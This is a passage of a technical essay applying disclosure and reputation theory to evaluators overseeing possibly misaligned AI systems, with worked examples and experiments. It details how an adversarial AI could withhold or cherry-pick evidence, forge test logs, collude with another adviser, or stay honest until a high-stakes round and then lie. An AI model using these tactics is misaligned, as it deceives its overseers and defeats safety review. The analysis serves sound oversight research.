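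Milgrom credits the short proof to Sanford Grossman. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will report something else only if it leaves the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the truth would. By Bayes' rule, the buyer's estimates must equal the true values on average. Since they are also never too low, they must be right every time.

In another equilibrium, similar to babbling, the buyer ignores every report and the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom dismisses this equilibrium because a buyer shown precise proof would want to act on it.

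### Why reversal gains the AI nothing

The relabelling proof assumed that the AI could obtain the same decisions in every state. When the evaluator demands evidence, the decisions the AI can obtain depend on the state. Suppose the evaluator releases each change to the smallest share of users consistent with the evidence. Then no change goes to more users than it should, whatever the AI wants. If a change should go to 20% of users, the AI can get 20% by proving this or 10% by staying silent. It can't get 40%, even if it knows the rule perfectly, because it can't prove that the change should go to 40%.

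An adversarial AI can still do harm by withholding favorable evidence. In the yes-or-no example, where safe and unsafe changes are equally likely, it stays silent about the safe ones, so the evaluator rejects every change and is right half the time. If the AI is honest with probability q, the evaluator's worst-case accuracy is (1 + q)/2, compared with q if the evaluator believes claims without evidence and 0.5 if it ignores the AI.

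But assuming the worst when the AI is silent works badly against an adversary if most changes are safe. If 95% are safe, an adversary can say nothing and the evaluator will reject every change, which is right only 5% of the time, while approving everything would be right 95% of the time. An evaluator who doesn't know what the AI wants should therefore stick to its default decision when the AI is silent and change it only when given proof. The drawback is that an approval-seeking AI will then never reveal an unsafe change. The evaluator can use silence as evidence only if it knows what the AI wants.

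### When the AI may have nothing to show

Unravelling also depends on the AI having evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces a line of work, including a 1985 model by Ronald Dye, in which unravelling fails because the sender may have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none.

Suppose the AI in the release example has evidence only half the time. In equilibrium, it shows proof that a change deserves release to 40% or 100% of users, and hides proof that a change deserves only 10% or 20%. The evaluator can't tell hidden evidence from missing evidence, so it releases to 33% of users whenever the AI is silent. That is less than the 42.5% that changes without evidence deserve on average, but more than the hidden changes deserve. Even if the AI has evidence 90% of the time, the evaluator still releases to 20% of users after silence, twice what the worst change deserves.

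An evaluator could avoid rewarding concealment by assuming the worst whenever the AI is silent. Every AI with evidence would then disclose it, but every change without evidence would go to only 10% of users. This extreme scepticism works perfectly against a fully informed AI, but here its average squared error would be 0.114, barely better than the 0.122 from ignoring the AI. Releasing to 33% of users after silence would reduce the error to 0.074.

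*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) lists the burden of producing evidence as another reason unravelling can fail. If proving anything is as bad for the AI as losing 15 percentage points of release, unravelling stops one step early. An AI whose change deserves 20% would be left with the equivalent of only 5% after proving it, so it stays silent and gets 15%.

### Evidence that is true but incomplete

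When the decision is yes or no, the AI has less reason to be precise. In the release example, the AI supplies proof for the best change because more proof leads to a larger release. If the evaluator could only approve or reject, the AI would gain nothing by offering further proof for a change that would be approved anyway. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies how much a sender can hide when the receiver has only a few possible decisions.

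For example, suppose approving a change is equally likely to be worth −5, −2, 1 or 2 to the evaluator, and rejecting it is worth 0. The AI wants approval. It can prove a change's exact value, or prove only that the value isn't −5. If it proves only that for every change worth more than −5, those changes are worth 1/3 on average, so a trusting evaluator approves them. The AI gets 75% of changes approved, and the evaluator earns an average of 0.25 per change. A sceptical evaluator would assume that any change shown only not to be worth −5 is worth −2, and reject it. The AI would then have to prove the exact value of the good changes to get them approved, and the evaluator would earn an average of 0.75 per change.

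If the AI could fully commit to a policy in advance, as in Bayesian persuasion, it could get 80% of changes approved by also passing a random fifth of the worst ones. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) shows that a sender relying on evidence can match its commitment payoff only if some best policy under commitment leads to a definite decision in every state. Here the best policy relies on chance, so an AI limited to evidence gets slightly less than 80% approved.

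Selection is a problem even when every piece of evidence is genuine. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's observations. In equilibrium the salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those shown.

An AI that chooses which test results to show can mislead an evaluator more when it has more results to choose from. Suppose a safe change passes any given test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 50% of the time. If the evaluator picks two tests and the change passes both, the probability that it is safe rises from 50% to 76%. If the AI runs ten tests and shows only two passes, the probability rises only to 50.3%, because an unsafe change almost always passes at least two tests out of ten. An evaluator who doesn't know about the other eight tests will still put the probability at 76%.

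Selecting evidence can also be useful, since a sender who knows what the evaluator cares about can pick out what is relevant. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) shows that both senders and receivers can benefit from it. But in *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022), where the sender wants both to inform and to persuade, even a small desire to persuade can destroy much of the information if the sender can't commit in advance to how it will select evidence.

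### Checking one claim out of two

An evaluator often has time to check only part of what the AI says. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) ask what rule a listener should use to accept or reject a request when the right decision depends on two facts and the listener can check at most one.

Their rule is easiest to see with two cards, each equally likely to show any number from 1 to 9. The evaluator wants to accept if the cards add up to at least 11 and reject otherwise, while the sender always wants acceptance. The cards could represent a software change's scores on two safety tests, where the evaluator can rerun either test but not both. The sender claims a value for each card. The evaluator then checks the card with the higher claim, and accepts if the claims add up to at least 11 and the checked card matches its claim and is 7 or more.

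A sender holding 7 and 1 can get accepted by claiming 7 and 5, while a sender holding 6 and 5 is rejected despite having a good hand. Of the 81 possible hands, the rule wrongly accepts 12 and wrongly rejects 3, so it is right 81% of the time. Always rejecting is right 56% of the time. Checking a card at random and accepting if it is 6 or more, whatever the sender claims, is right 75% of the time.

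No rule that checks only one card can avoid all mistakes. The good hand (6, 5) shares its first card with the bad hand (6, 1) and its second with the bad hand (1, 5). Suppose the good hand makes the claim that gives it the best chance of acceptance. Let x be the probability that the evaluator then checks the first card and accepts, and y the probability that the evaluator checks the second card and accepts. The good hand is accepted with probability x + y. But if the bad hands make the same claim, (6, 1) is accepted with probability at least x, and (1, 5) with probability at least y. The expected number of mistakes over the three hands is therefore at least (1 − x − y) + x + y = 1. The card rule makes its one mistake by rejecting the good hand.

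The AI can exploit the rule only by choosing which card the evaluator sees, and a hand without a 7, 8 or 9 fails whichever card the AI shows. An adversarial AI would therefore make the evaluator reject every good hand but accept only the 12 bad hands that contain one of those cards. The evaluator would then be right 41% of the time, compared with 96% if the AI is truthful. Using the rule beats always rejecting when q, the probability that the AI is truthful, is above about 27%. Believing the AI without any check beats always rejecting only when q is above 56%.

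Glazer and Rubinstein's rule can also be part of an equilibrium, but only if the sender varies its lies. If the hands (7, 1), (7, 2) and (7, 3) all claimed to be (7, 4), three quarters of the claims to be (7, 4) would be false, and the evaluator would want to reject them. A capable AI might choose its lies to give the evaluator this reason to abandon the rule, so the evaluator is safer if it commits to the rule. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) notes that the best rule for some other problems has to be random.

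Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tried the card game with 192 students at the University of Nottingham. For half of the students, the receiver chose which card to check, and for the other half, the sender chose which card to show. Each student played 30 rounds in a fixed role, with a new partner drawn at random each round. Nobody told the receivers about the optimal rule.

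Senders lied about roughly four fifths of bad hands in both versions. When a bad hand contained a high card, they usually told the truth about that card and inflated the other. Receivers who chose which card to check picked the higher claim only 65% of the time, which made them less accurate. The table shows how often different rules would have been right against the same senders. Every rule with a check also requires a claimed total of at least 11.

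| Receiver's rule | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always reject | 56% |
| Check the lower claim, accept if true | 75% |
| Check a random claim, accept if true | 79% |
| Check the higher claim, accept if true | 83% |
| Check the higher claim, accept if true and at least 7 | 85% |
| What receivers actually did | 78% |

The optimal rule came within 1% of the best result possible with full knowledge of how these senders behaved. It did better than the 81% that theory predicted, partly because some senders admitted to having bad hands.

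Receivers did about equally well when the sender chose the card, with 77% of decisions correct. Senders showed their higher card, the one the receiver should want to see, 96% of the time. An evaluator may therefore lose little by letting an approval-seeking AI choose which claim to prove, as long as the evaluator sets a high enough standard.

### Forged proof

All of this depends on the AI being unable to fake what the evaluator accepts as proof. Even a detailed test log is only a claim if the AI wrote it. The evaluator can get evidence by rerunning the test, provided the AI hasn't tampered with it.

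Suppose safe and unsafe changes are equally likely, and an approval-seeking AI can forge convincing proof of safety for a share f of the unsafe ones. With the unequal stakes used earlier (1 for approving a safe change, −2 for an unsafe one, 0 for rejecting), an evaluator who approves whenever it sees proof earns 0.5 − f on average. This beats rejecting everything only while f is below one half. At f = 1, the proof carries no information and the evaluator loses 0.5 per change on average, the same as if it had believed the AI without proof. If the AI can also forge proof of danger, it can again exploit a contrarian as easily as a believer.

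Publishing the standard of proof may make forgery easier. In *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, by Glazer and Rubinstein (2012), a listener announces a set of conditions, and the speaker presents a profile that meets them but may be false. The conditions screen out liars only if liars have trouble finding a false profile that meets them. It may be reasonable to assume that people will have this trouble, but not that a capable AI will.

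But proof can be useful even if it can be faked. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, studies courts and regulators that use evidence whose cost depends on how a party has behaved. He argues that evidence nobody can falsify is unlikely to be the best choice for the legal system, even when it is available. If a false proof would cost the AI more than it gains from an approval, the evaluator can rely on the proofs it receives. However, an AI may need little more than computing time to forge one.

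### Advisers who want opposite things

A second adviser can replace some of the evaluator's scepticism. In 1986, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts examined the old idea that competition between interested parties brings out the truth. They found that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows what an adviser wants may not need a second one, because the decision-maker's scepticism already forces the first to disclose information. Opposed advisers help most when the decision-maker lacks that knowledge or sophistication.

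In the example with four possible release shares, we can add a second AI that has the same evidence but wants the smallest release. The evaluator now believes any proof it sees and releases to the average, 42.5%, if it sees none. The first AI proves the right share if it is 100%, and the second proves it if it is 10%, 20% or 40%. The evaluator therefore always gets the right answer, without having to draw conclusions from silence or know which AI wants what.

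This works only if, whenever the evaluator is about to make a wrong decision, at least one adviser prefers the right decision and can prove it is right. If both advisers wanted large releases, neither would disclose a share below 42.5%, and this trusting evaluator would release those changes too widely.

Opposed advisers also solve part of the problem of missing evidence. If, as before, evidence exists only half the time, and both AIs have it when it exists, one of them will always want to show it, so silence from both means there is none. The evaluator can then release to 42.5% without rewarding concealment, and its average squared error falls from 0.074 to 0.061.

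With cheap talk alone, hearing opposed AIs doesn't help the evaluator in this example, because one always asks for more and the other for less, whatever the truth. Researchers who propose *debate* between AIs hope that argument can replace hard evidence. Two AIs argue for opposite answers and a human picks a winner. The theory is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The goal of the AIs in a debate is to win, whereas the AIs considered here have preferences about the decision itself.

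### Competition among misaligned AIs

Real AI systems may be misaligned in different ways without being direct opponents. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when a user can get the benefit of an aligned AI by consulting several misaligned ones. Their key assumption is that some weighted mix of the AIs' aims comes close to the user's own. If Uᵢ(d, t) is the payoff of AI number i from decision d in state t, and u(d, t) is the user's, there must be weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

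w₁U₁(d, t) + … + wₖUₖ(d, t) + c

is within ε of u(d, t) for every decision and state. For example, several medical AIs might all want good treatment for patients, but each also favours the drugs of the company that sponsors it. No single AI is aligned with the doctor, but their biases cancel out on average.

Each AI commits to a policy for conversations, and the user learns all the policies before responding. Suppose any one of the AIs could tell the user enough to identify the best decision. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the user then does almost as well as with a perfectly aligned AI, losing at most 2ε.

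To see why, take any equilibrium and suppose one AI switched to the policy an aligned AI would use. The user would then do at least as well as with an aligned adviser, and the outcome would be the same whichever AI switched. In equilibrium no AI gains by switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs can't rise. That average, plus the constant, is within ε of the user's payoff both before and after the switch, so the switch gains the user at most 2ε.

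The AIs have to take each other into account. In one example, a judge earns 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor earns 2 if the judge convicts a guilty defendant, 1 if the judge convicts an innocent one and 0 if the judge acquits. The defence lawyer earns 2 if the judge acquits an innocent defendant, 1 if the judge acquits a guilty one and 0 if the judge convicts. The prosecutor's and lawyer's payoffs always add up to the judge's.

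If each lawyer plans as if the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reveals just enough to get all the innocent and half the guilty acquitted. The judge then earns 5/3 on average, the same as from convicting everyone, but would earn 2 with full information. This isn't an equilibrium, because the prosecutor earns 2/3 on average and could earn 4/3 by revealing who is guilty. The defence lawyer can't take that information back, so the judge gets every verdict right.

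In a second version of the model, the user tries out all the AIs and then relies on only one. The same 2ε limit holds without assuming that one AI could tell the user everything needed. An AI that the user didn't pick still has a stake in the user's decisions, so it has a reason to offer a more helpful policy than the chosen AI does.

The theorem does not cover an approval-seeking AI paired with one that always wants rejection. Neither cares whether a change is safe, so no mix of their aims resembles the evaluator's. Competition between them still works if they can commit, because whenever the evaluator would approve or reject a change while still in doubt, the AI that wants the opposite decision gains by revealing the truth.

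Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of AIs can match a person's values better than any single AI. They had GPT-4.1 write 100 variations of a prompt asking for film ratings, and compared each version's ratings with the average human ones. The best weighted mix had about 71% less squared error than the best single version. A plain average did worse than the best single version, so the improvement depended on the weights. On 1,000 ethical scenarios the best mix reduced the error by about 52%, but GPT-4.1-mini supplied both the AIs' ratings and the target ratings. Weighted mixes also did better in a further test, which used real survey answers and the opinions of nine language models.

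They also simulated the competition, with up to six advisers whose aims came from tables of payoffs. The user's result in the worst equilibrium never fell below the theoretical guarantee, and adding a second adviser usually helped a great deal. The advisers were optimisation routines, so these results do not show how language models would compete.

The theorem requires a lot of the user, who must know every AI's policy and draw the right conclusions from everything the AIs say. Collina and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the commitment assumption may fit less well as AI systems start to adapt over time.

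### Shared biases and deals

If developers all aim for alignment and miss in independent directions, a large group of AIs will probably be close to aligned on average. For a choice between two decisions with two possible states, Collina and colleagues' formula requires 254 AIs to be 95% sure that ε is at most 0.1 when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

Consulting more AIs doesn't help with a bias they all share. Suppose all the medical AIs also prefer prescribing some drug to prescribing none. Averaging cancels their preferences between drugs but not their preference for prescribing something. If that preference outweighs their concern for patients, none of them gains by revealing that a patient needs no treatment. AIs trained on similar data or by similar methods could easily share a bias like this, and copies of one model would share all their biases.

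Advisers with opposed aims can also make deals to withhold evidence. Suppose one AI wants every change approved, another wants every change rejected, and both can prove whether each of two changes is safe. Without evidence, the evaluator would approve the first change, which is unsafe, and reject the second, which is safe. If the first is approved, the approval-seeking AI gains 3 points and the other loses 1. If the second is rejected, the approval-seeking AI loses 1 and the other gains 3. If both stay silent, each ends up 2 points better off than if both had disclosed, and the evaluator gets both decisions wrong.

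The theorem doesn't rule out such deals, because an equilibrium only requires that no AI can gain by changing its policy alone. Here each AI would gain 1 more by breaking the deal while the other kept it, so the deal needs enforcement. The AIs could enforce it if they advised the same evaluator repeatedly and each could see whether the other had kept the deal. An evaluator can make this harder by hiding each AI's disclosures from the other, though copies of the same model might coordinate without seeing them.

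## Evaluators who learn from the AI's record

The rules discussed so far mostly fix the evaluator's response to each message in advance. An evaluator who makes many decisions, and later finds out which were right, can instead adjust its trust as the AI's record grows. It will soon learn to believe an honest AI and to believe the opposite of what a habitual liar says. A strategic AI is harder to learn about, because it can choose its messages based on how they will make its record look.

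### Honest while little is at stake

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a sender whose motives the receiver doesn't know. The sender becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. It may eventually benefit from using that credibility to deceive the receiver, so an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend for a while.

Suppose an evaluator decides on ten software changes, one after another, and learns after each decision whether the change was safe. Each change is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The penalty for a wrong decision is 1 in each of the first nine rounds and 20 in the tenth. The evaluator believes the AI until its first false report and ignores it from then on.

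If an adversarial AI lies immediately, the evaluator loses 1 in the first round and, on average, half of the remaining 28, for a total of 15. If the AI tells the truth nine times and lies about the tenth change, the evaluator loses 20. An evaluator who ignored the AI from the start would lose 14.5.

Whether it pays to wait depends on the stakes. By telling the truth, the AI gives up the half of each stake that it would have gained from an evaluator who ignored it. When it finally lies, it gains a whole stake instead of half. Its net gain from lying for the first time in round k is therefore

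(stake in round k − sum of all earlier stakes)/2.

In the example this is (20 − 9)/2 = 5.5. If all ten stakes were equal, the AI would do best to lie at once, and the evaluator would lose only half a point more than if it ignored the AI. The same is true if the stakes start at 1 and double every round, because each stake then exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by only 1. An evaluator who controls the order of its decisions can therefore start with small stakes, as long as it doesn't raise them too fast. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) also finds that stakes rise over time when the potential conflict is large, though in its model the receiver privately knows how large the conflict is.

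The prospect of future trust can also make a misaligned party useful. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives an example about conduct instead of messages, in which a board fills a post five times. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 per term. A more effective candidate is worth 1 if he follows the board's policy and 0 if he follows the opposite policy, and the board thinks there is a one-third chance that he shares its aims. For a single term, the board would choose the safe candidate. Over five terms, there is an equilibrium in which the effective candidate follows the board's policy for the first three terms whatever his real aims, and does so half the time in the fourth if his aims are opposed. The board gets about 4.2 in total, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate.

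### When an error may be an honest mistake

Dropping the AI after its first false report makes sense only if an honest AI is never wrong. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to senders with imperfect information. The public then can't tell a lie from a mistake, so a dishonest sender can manipulate the public repeatedly, and the public never becomes certain that the sender is dishonest.

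Suppose an honest AI's reports are correct 90% of the time and the evaluator expects a misaligned AI's reports to be correct half the time. An evaluator who is 80% sure that the AI is honest becomes 44% sure after one false report, then 82% sure after three correct ones. The AI can therefore lie about an important change and regain its credibility by telling the truth about three minor ones.

A long record can also give the AI the advantages of commitment. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) models an institution that always wants the public to take the same action and makes regular announcements to it. The public thinks the institution may be following a fixed policy of partial honesty. When its reputation is very high, the institution lies whenever lying helps it, and the public still follows its advice. At lower reputations it mixes truth and lies.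 If the institution is very patient and the fixed policy it imitates is close to the best one for the institution, it can get close to the payoff it would have under Bayesian persuasion. The public, like the judge facing the prosecutor, may then gain almost nothing from the announcements.

A simulation in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) shows that an evaluator who learns may still gain little. A professor always wants a recruiter to hire the student, but only a third of students are strong. The recruiter gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one. Both learn by trial and error, and the recruiter sees the professor's policy before each batch of letters. The professor learned either to recommend all the strong students and 45% of the weak ones, or to withhold recommendations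 from exactly those students and recommend the rest. The recruiter learned to interpret both policies but gained only 0.06 per student on average, compared with 0.33 under full information.

### A record built to be disbelieved

An evaluator who learns to believe the opposite of what the AI reports gives the AI a second way to prepare for the decisive round. The AI can lie about minor changes until the evaluator expects lies, then tell the truth about a major one.

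Suppose the evaluator in the ten-round example believes each report with probability

(1 + number of true reports so far)/(2 + number of reports so far),

and otherwise reverses it. It starts at one half. After nine true reports it believes the AI with probability 10/11, and after nine false ones it reverses the AI with probability 10/11. An adversary can build either record. In both cases the evaluator loses about 1.9 over the first nine rounds and 18.2 in the tenth, or 20.1 in all. The AI gives up nothing by building a bad reputation instead of a good one.

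The table gives the evaluator's average total loss under several rules. The total at stake is 29.

| Evaluator's rule | Honest AI | Liar who does not adapt | Adversary who knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always believe | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| Always reverse | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Always ignore | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Believe until the first lie, then ignore | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Believe in proportion to the record | 3.7 | 3.7 | 20.1 |
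| Believe or reverse, whichever has been right more often | 0 | 1 | 29 |

Both of the middle learning rules are safer than always believing or always reversing, but an adversarial AI can still make an evaluator who uses them do worse than one who ignores it. The last rule learns fastest but gives no protection. If the evaluator believes the AI when the record is tied, the AI lies in the first round. The evaluator then reverses the second report, which is true, and the record is tied again. The AI can repeat this until the evaluator has made all ten decisions wrongly.

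An informed party can also prepare by seeming ignorant. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who may have secret intelligence about a target. A spy who has it leaves it unused for a time, so the target comes to think the spy has none and acts more openly.

### Twenty rounds in the laboratory

*An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) tested whether people fall for a well-timed lie. Students in Paris played a twenty-round game. In each round, the sender learned whether the state was 0 or 1 and sent the receiver a report, which could be false. The receiver then chose a number between 0 and 1, scoring higher the closer it was to the true state, and learned the true state afterward. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other.

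One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The others were people whose payoffs were exactly opposed to the receiver's. Receivers knew these proportions and knew that human senders lied in about half of the rounds, but in the main version they were not told what the human senders wanted. Human senders had to lie about ten times in total, but could choose when.

In equilibrium, a human sender lies in the first round 48% of the time. A human sender who hasn't lied yet does so in the next three rounds with probabilities of 46%, 39% and 20%, and always lies in the fifth. So only 14% of human senders should tell the truth four times and then lie. The share can't be much higher, because if these deceivers outnumbered the truthful computers, the receiver would do best to treat the fifth message as more likely false than true, and a human sender would then gain by telling the truth.

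In the experiment, 28% of human senders used this tactic, twice the predicted share. They earned an average of 361 points over the first five rounds, while senders who lied earlier earned 292. In equilibrium, both groups would have earned the same.

The receivers made this possible. In equilibrium, a receiver who has seen no lie chooses a number 0.08 away from the message in the fourth round and 0.35 away in the fifth. Real receivers did not suddenly become cautious. Their average distance from the message fell slowly, from 0.33 in the first round to just under 0.29 in the fifth. Of those who had seen four true reports, 57% grew more trusting through the fifth round. Only 24% grew more trusting and then turned cautious in the fifth. This group's expected earnings over the first five rounds were higher, at 695 points compared with 615.

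Deceivers slightly outnumbered the computers, so a fifth-round message from a sender with a perfect record was about as likely to be false as true. The receivers would have done best to ignore it.

Ettinger and Jehiel explain the mistake by supposing that about three quarters of the players reasoned coarsely. A coarse receiver assumes that a human sender is equally likely to lie in every round. Each true report then doubles the odds that the sender is a computer. After four true reports, the receiver is 80% sure that it is and sees only a 10% chance of a lie in the fifth round. The receiver applies Bayes' rule correctly but overlooks that the sender can choose when to lie. An evaluator who judges an AI by its overall accuracy makes the same mistake.

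Experience helped receivers somewhat. Students played the game five times with changing partners. In the last two games, 30% of receivers who had met a deceiver of this kind turned cautious in the fifth round, compared with 3% of those who hadn't. When receivers also knew that the human senders' interests were opposed to theirs, the 30% rose to 60%, and from the third game on the tactic no longer earned significantly more than lying earlier. The tactic almost disappeared, at 5%, when the game ended with the fifth round. Neither the equilibrium nor the coarse-reasoning model explains that result.

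Hardly any receivers could have fallen for the mirror tactic in this game. A computer never lied, so one false report showed that the opponent was human, and the best response was to ignore all later reports. Receivers did roughly that, choosing numbers 0.475 away from the message on average, though this varied a lot. They had a good reason to ignore a known liar, but an evaluator may lack that reason if it thinks the AI might be a liar who does not adapt.

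People also protect their credibility when their interests are less opposed. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports a joint-investment experiment in which leaders held back advice to invest, even when it might have been profitable, so that followers would trust them later.

### When good advice looks suspicious

When evaluators learn from an AI's record, this can also change what an aligned AI says. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers a decision-maker who suspects an adviser of bias, even though the two want exactly the same thing. The adviser may misreport now so that the decision-maker will trust its good advice later.

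Applied to software changes, the model has two rounds. In each round, the change is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the AI sees a signal of which it is. The signal is correct with a probability between one half and one. The AI can only talk to the evaluator, who can't commit to a response in advance or reward the AI for accuracy. The evaluator releases the change to a share of users equal to the probability it assigns to the change being safe, and later learns whether it was safe. An aligned AI shares the evaluator's aims, while a biased one always wants the largest release. Both care about their reputation only because it influences the evaluator's second decision.

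The second round is the last, so neither kind of AI has a reputation to protect. An aligned AI tells the truth and a biased one says "safe", unless the evaluator ignores both. An evaluator who trusts the AI more responds more strongly to "safe", so both kinds of AI benefit from having a good reputation when the second round begins.

In the first round, a biased AI says "safe" more often than an aligned one, so saying "safe" lowers the evaluator's trust in the AI even when it turns out to be correct. Suppose the evaluator initially sees a 50% chance that the AI is aligned, the sign is right 75% of the time, an aligned AI reports it truthfully, and a biased AI always says "safe".

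| First report | How it turned out | Evaluator's probability that the AI is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | Correct | 43% |
| "Safe" | Wrong | 20% |
| "Unsafe" | Correct or wrong | 100% |

An aligned AI that sees a sign of safety must choose between a better decision now and more influence later. With these numbers, honesty breaks down when the second decision matters more than about twelve times as much to it as the first. (A biased AI will always say "safe", as assumed, if the second decision matters no more than about 1.6 times as much to it as the first.)

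Morris proves that when the second decision matters enough, the first report conveys no information. If aligned AIs say "unsafe" more often to look unbiased, the evaluator learns less about the change from that report, so an AI loses less by giving it falsely. The evaluator also becomes more suspicious of "safe", and a biased AI gains less by saying it. In the end, neither kind of AI reports anything the evaluator can use, and the aligned AI's caution doesn't improve its reputation.

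Using the record may also make a biased AI say "safe" less often and reveal which kind of AI the evaluator has. Morris shows that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice. If aligned AIs still tell the truth in both rounds, the evaluator gains from using the record. If the first report becomes worthless, the evaluator would have done better to promise not to hold it against the AI.

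The result depends heavily on the kind of misalignment the evaluator suspects. If the evaluator suspects an adversary, as in Sobel's model, an aligned AI can always tell the truth without harming its reputation, because no particular answer suggests bias. An AI that values honesty for its own sake is also less likely to misreport to protect its reputation. And if the AI can prove afterwards what it saw, the evaluator can punish misreporting directly.

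### A learning rule with a guarantee

The ten-round table suggests that an evaluator needs to learn gradually and make some of its choices at random. *Multiplicative weights*, a standard online learning algorithm, does both, and its guarantee holds whatever the AI's aims are.

The evaluator gives each of three rules (believe, reverse and ignore) a weight of 1. Ignoring the AI means making a default decision, such as approving every change. In each round the evaluator picks one of the rules at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and follows it. Once it learns the truth, it multiplies the weight of every rule that would have been wrong by e^(−η). The number η sets the speed of learning. For T rounds with equal stakes, a good choice is

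η = √((8 ln 3)/T).

With 1,000 rounds η is about 0.094, so a rule loses about 9% of its weight each time it would have been wrong.

The guarantee concerns the evaluator's *regret*, which here is its expected number of errors minus the number that the best of the three rules would have made over the same rounds. It is at most

√((T/2) ln 3),

or about 23 errors in 1,000 rounds.

The proof follows the total weight, which starts at 3. If the evaluator's chance of error in some round is p, a standard inequality known as Hoeffding's lemma implies that the round multiplies the total by at most e^(−ηp + η²/8). Frequent errors therefore shrink the total quickly. But the total can't fall below the weight of the best rule, which is e^(−ηM) if that rule would have made M errors. Writing E for the evaluator's expected errors over all the rounds,

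e^(−ηM) ≤ 3e^(−ηE + η²T/8), and so E ≤ M + (ln 3)/η + ηT/8.

With the chosen η, the last two terms add up to the bound.

The proof holds however the AI chooses its messages. As with the trust weight, the evaluator should assume that the AI knows the rule. The AI may also know the current weights and every past decision, and may plan its record hundreds of rounds ahead. But it must not know which rule the evaluator has drawn for the current round until it has sent its message.

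In a yes-or-no decision, either believing the AI or reversing its answer is right each time, so the better of these two strategies is wrong at most half the time. The evaluator's expected errors therefore can't exceed 523 in 1,000, whatever the AI does. If the AI always tells the truth or always lies, the evaluator makes only about 12 errors. Ignoring the AI helps when the default decision is usually right. If 95% of changes are safe, approving everything is wrong 50 times in 1,000, so the evaluator can expect at most 73 errors even against an adversary. These are averages, and at a 95% confidence level, bad luck could add up to about 39 errors.

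The AI can still betray the evaluator under this guarantee. If it tells the truth for 500 rounds and then lies for 500, the evaluator gets almost every decision in the second half wrong. But the AI has had to help the evaluator make about one right decision for every wrong one, so over all 1,000 rounds the evaluator does about as well as it would by tossing a coin.

The evaluator also has to find out whether each change was safe, including those it rejects. In practice, it may never learn this about rejected changes. It would then have to approve some changes just to learn from them, and the bound would be larger. An undiscovered lie does more damage, because it increases the weight the evaluator gives to believing the AI.

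### One decisive round

The bound grows with the stakes. If an error can cost up to S, the evaluator divides all losses by S before updating the weights, and its regret in terms of losses is at most

S√((T/2) ln 3).

In the ten-round example, S is 20 and the bound is about 47. Only 29 is at stake across all ten rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Changing the learning rate η doesn't solve the problem. An evaluator that sets η for errors with a loss of 1 is almost certain to believe the AI after nine true reports, and loses 19.9 on average if the tenth is a lie. If it sets η for errors with a loss of up to 20, the first nine rounds hardly affect the weights. It then loses about 15.6 in total to an AI that tells the truth nine times and then lies, which is close to the 14.5 it would lose by ignoring the AI. But it also loses 12.8 with an honest AI, so it gains little from good advice.

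The evaluator may be able to divide the decisive round into smaller ones. If it releases the tenth change to 5% of users first and a fault appears, the loss is 1 instead of 20. This works only if the fault appears in a small release, and an adversarial AI that knows how each change can fail would wait and lie about one that fails only at full scale.
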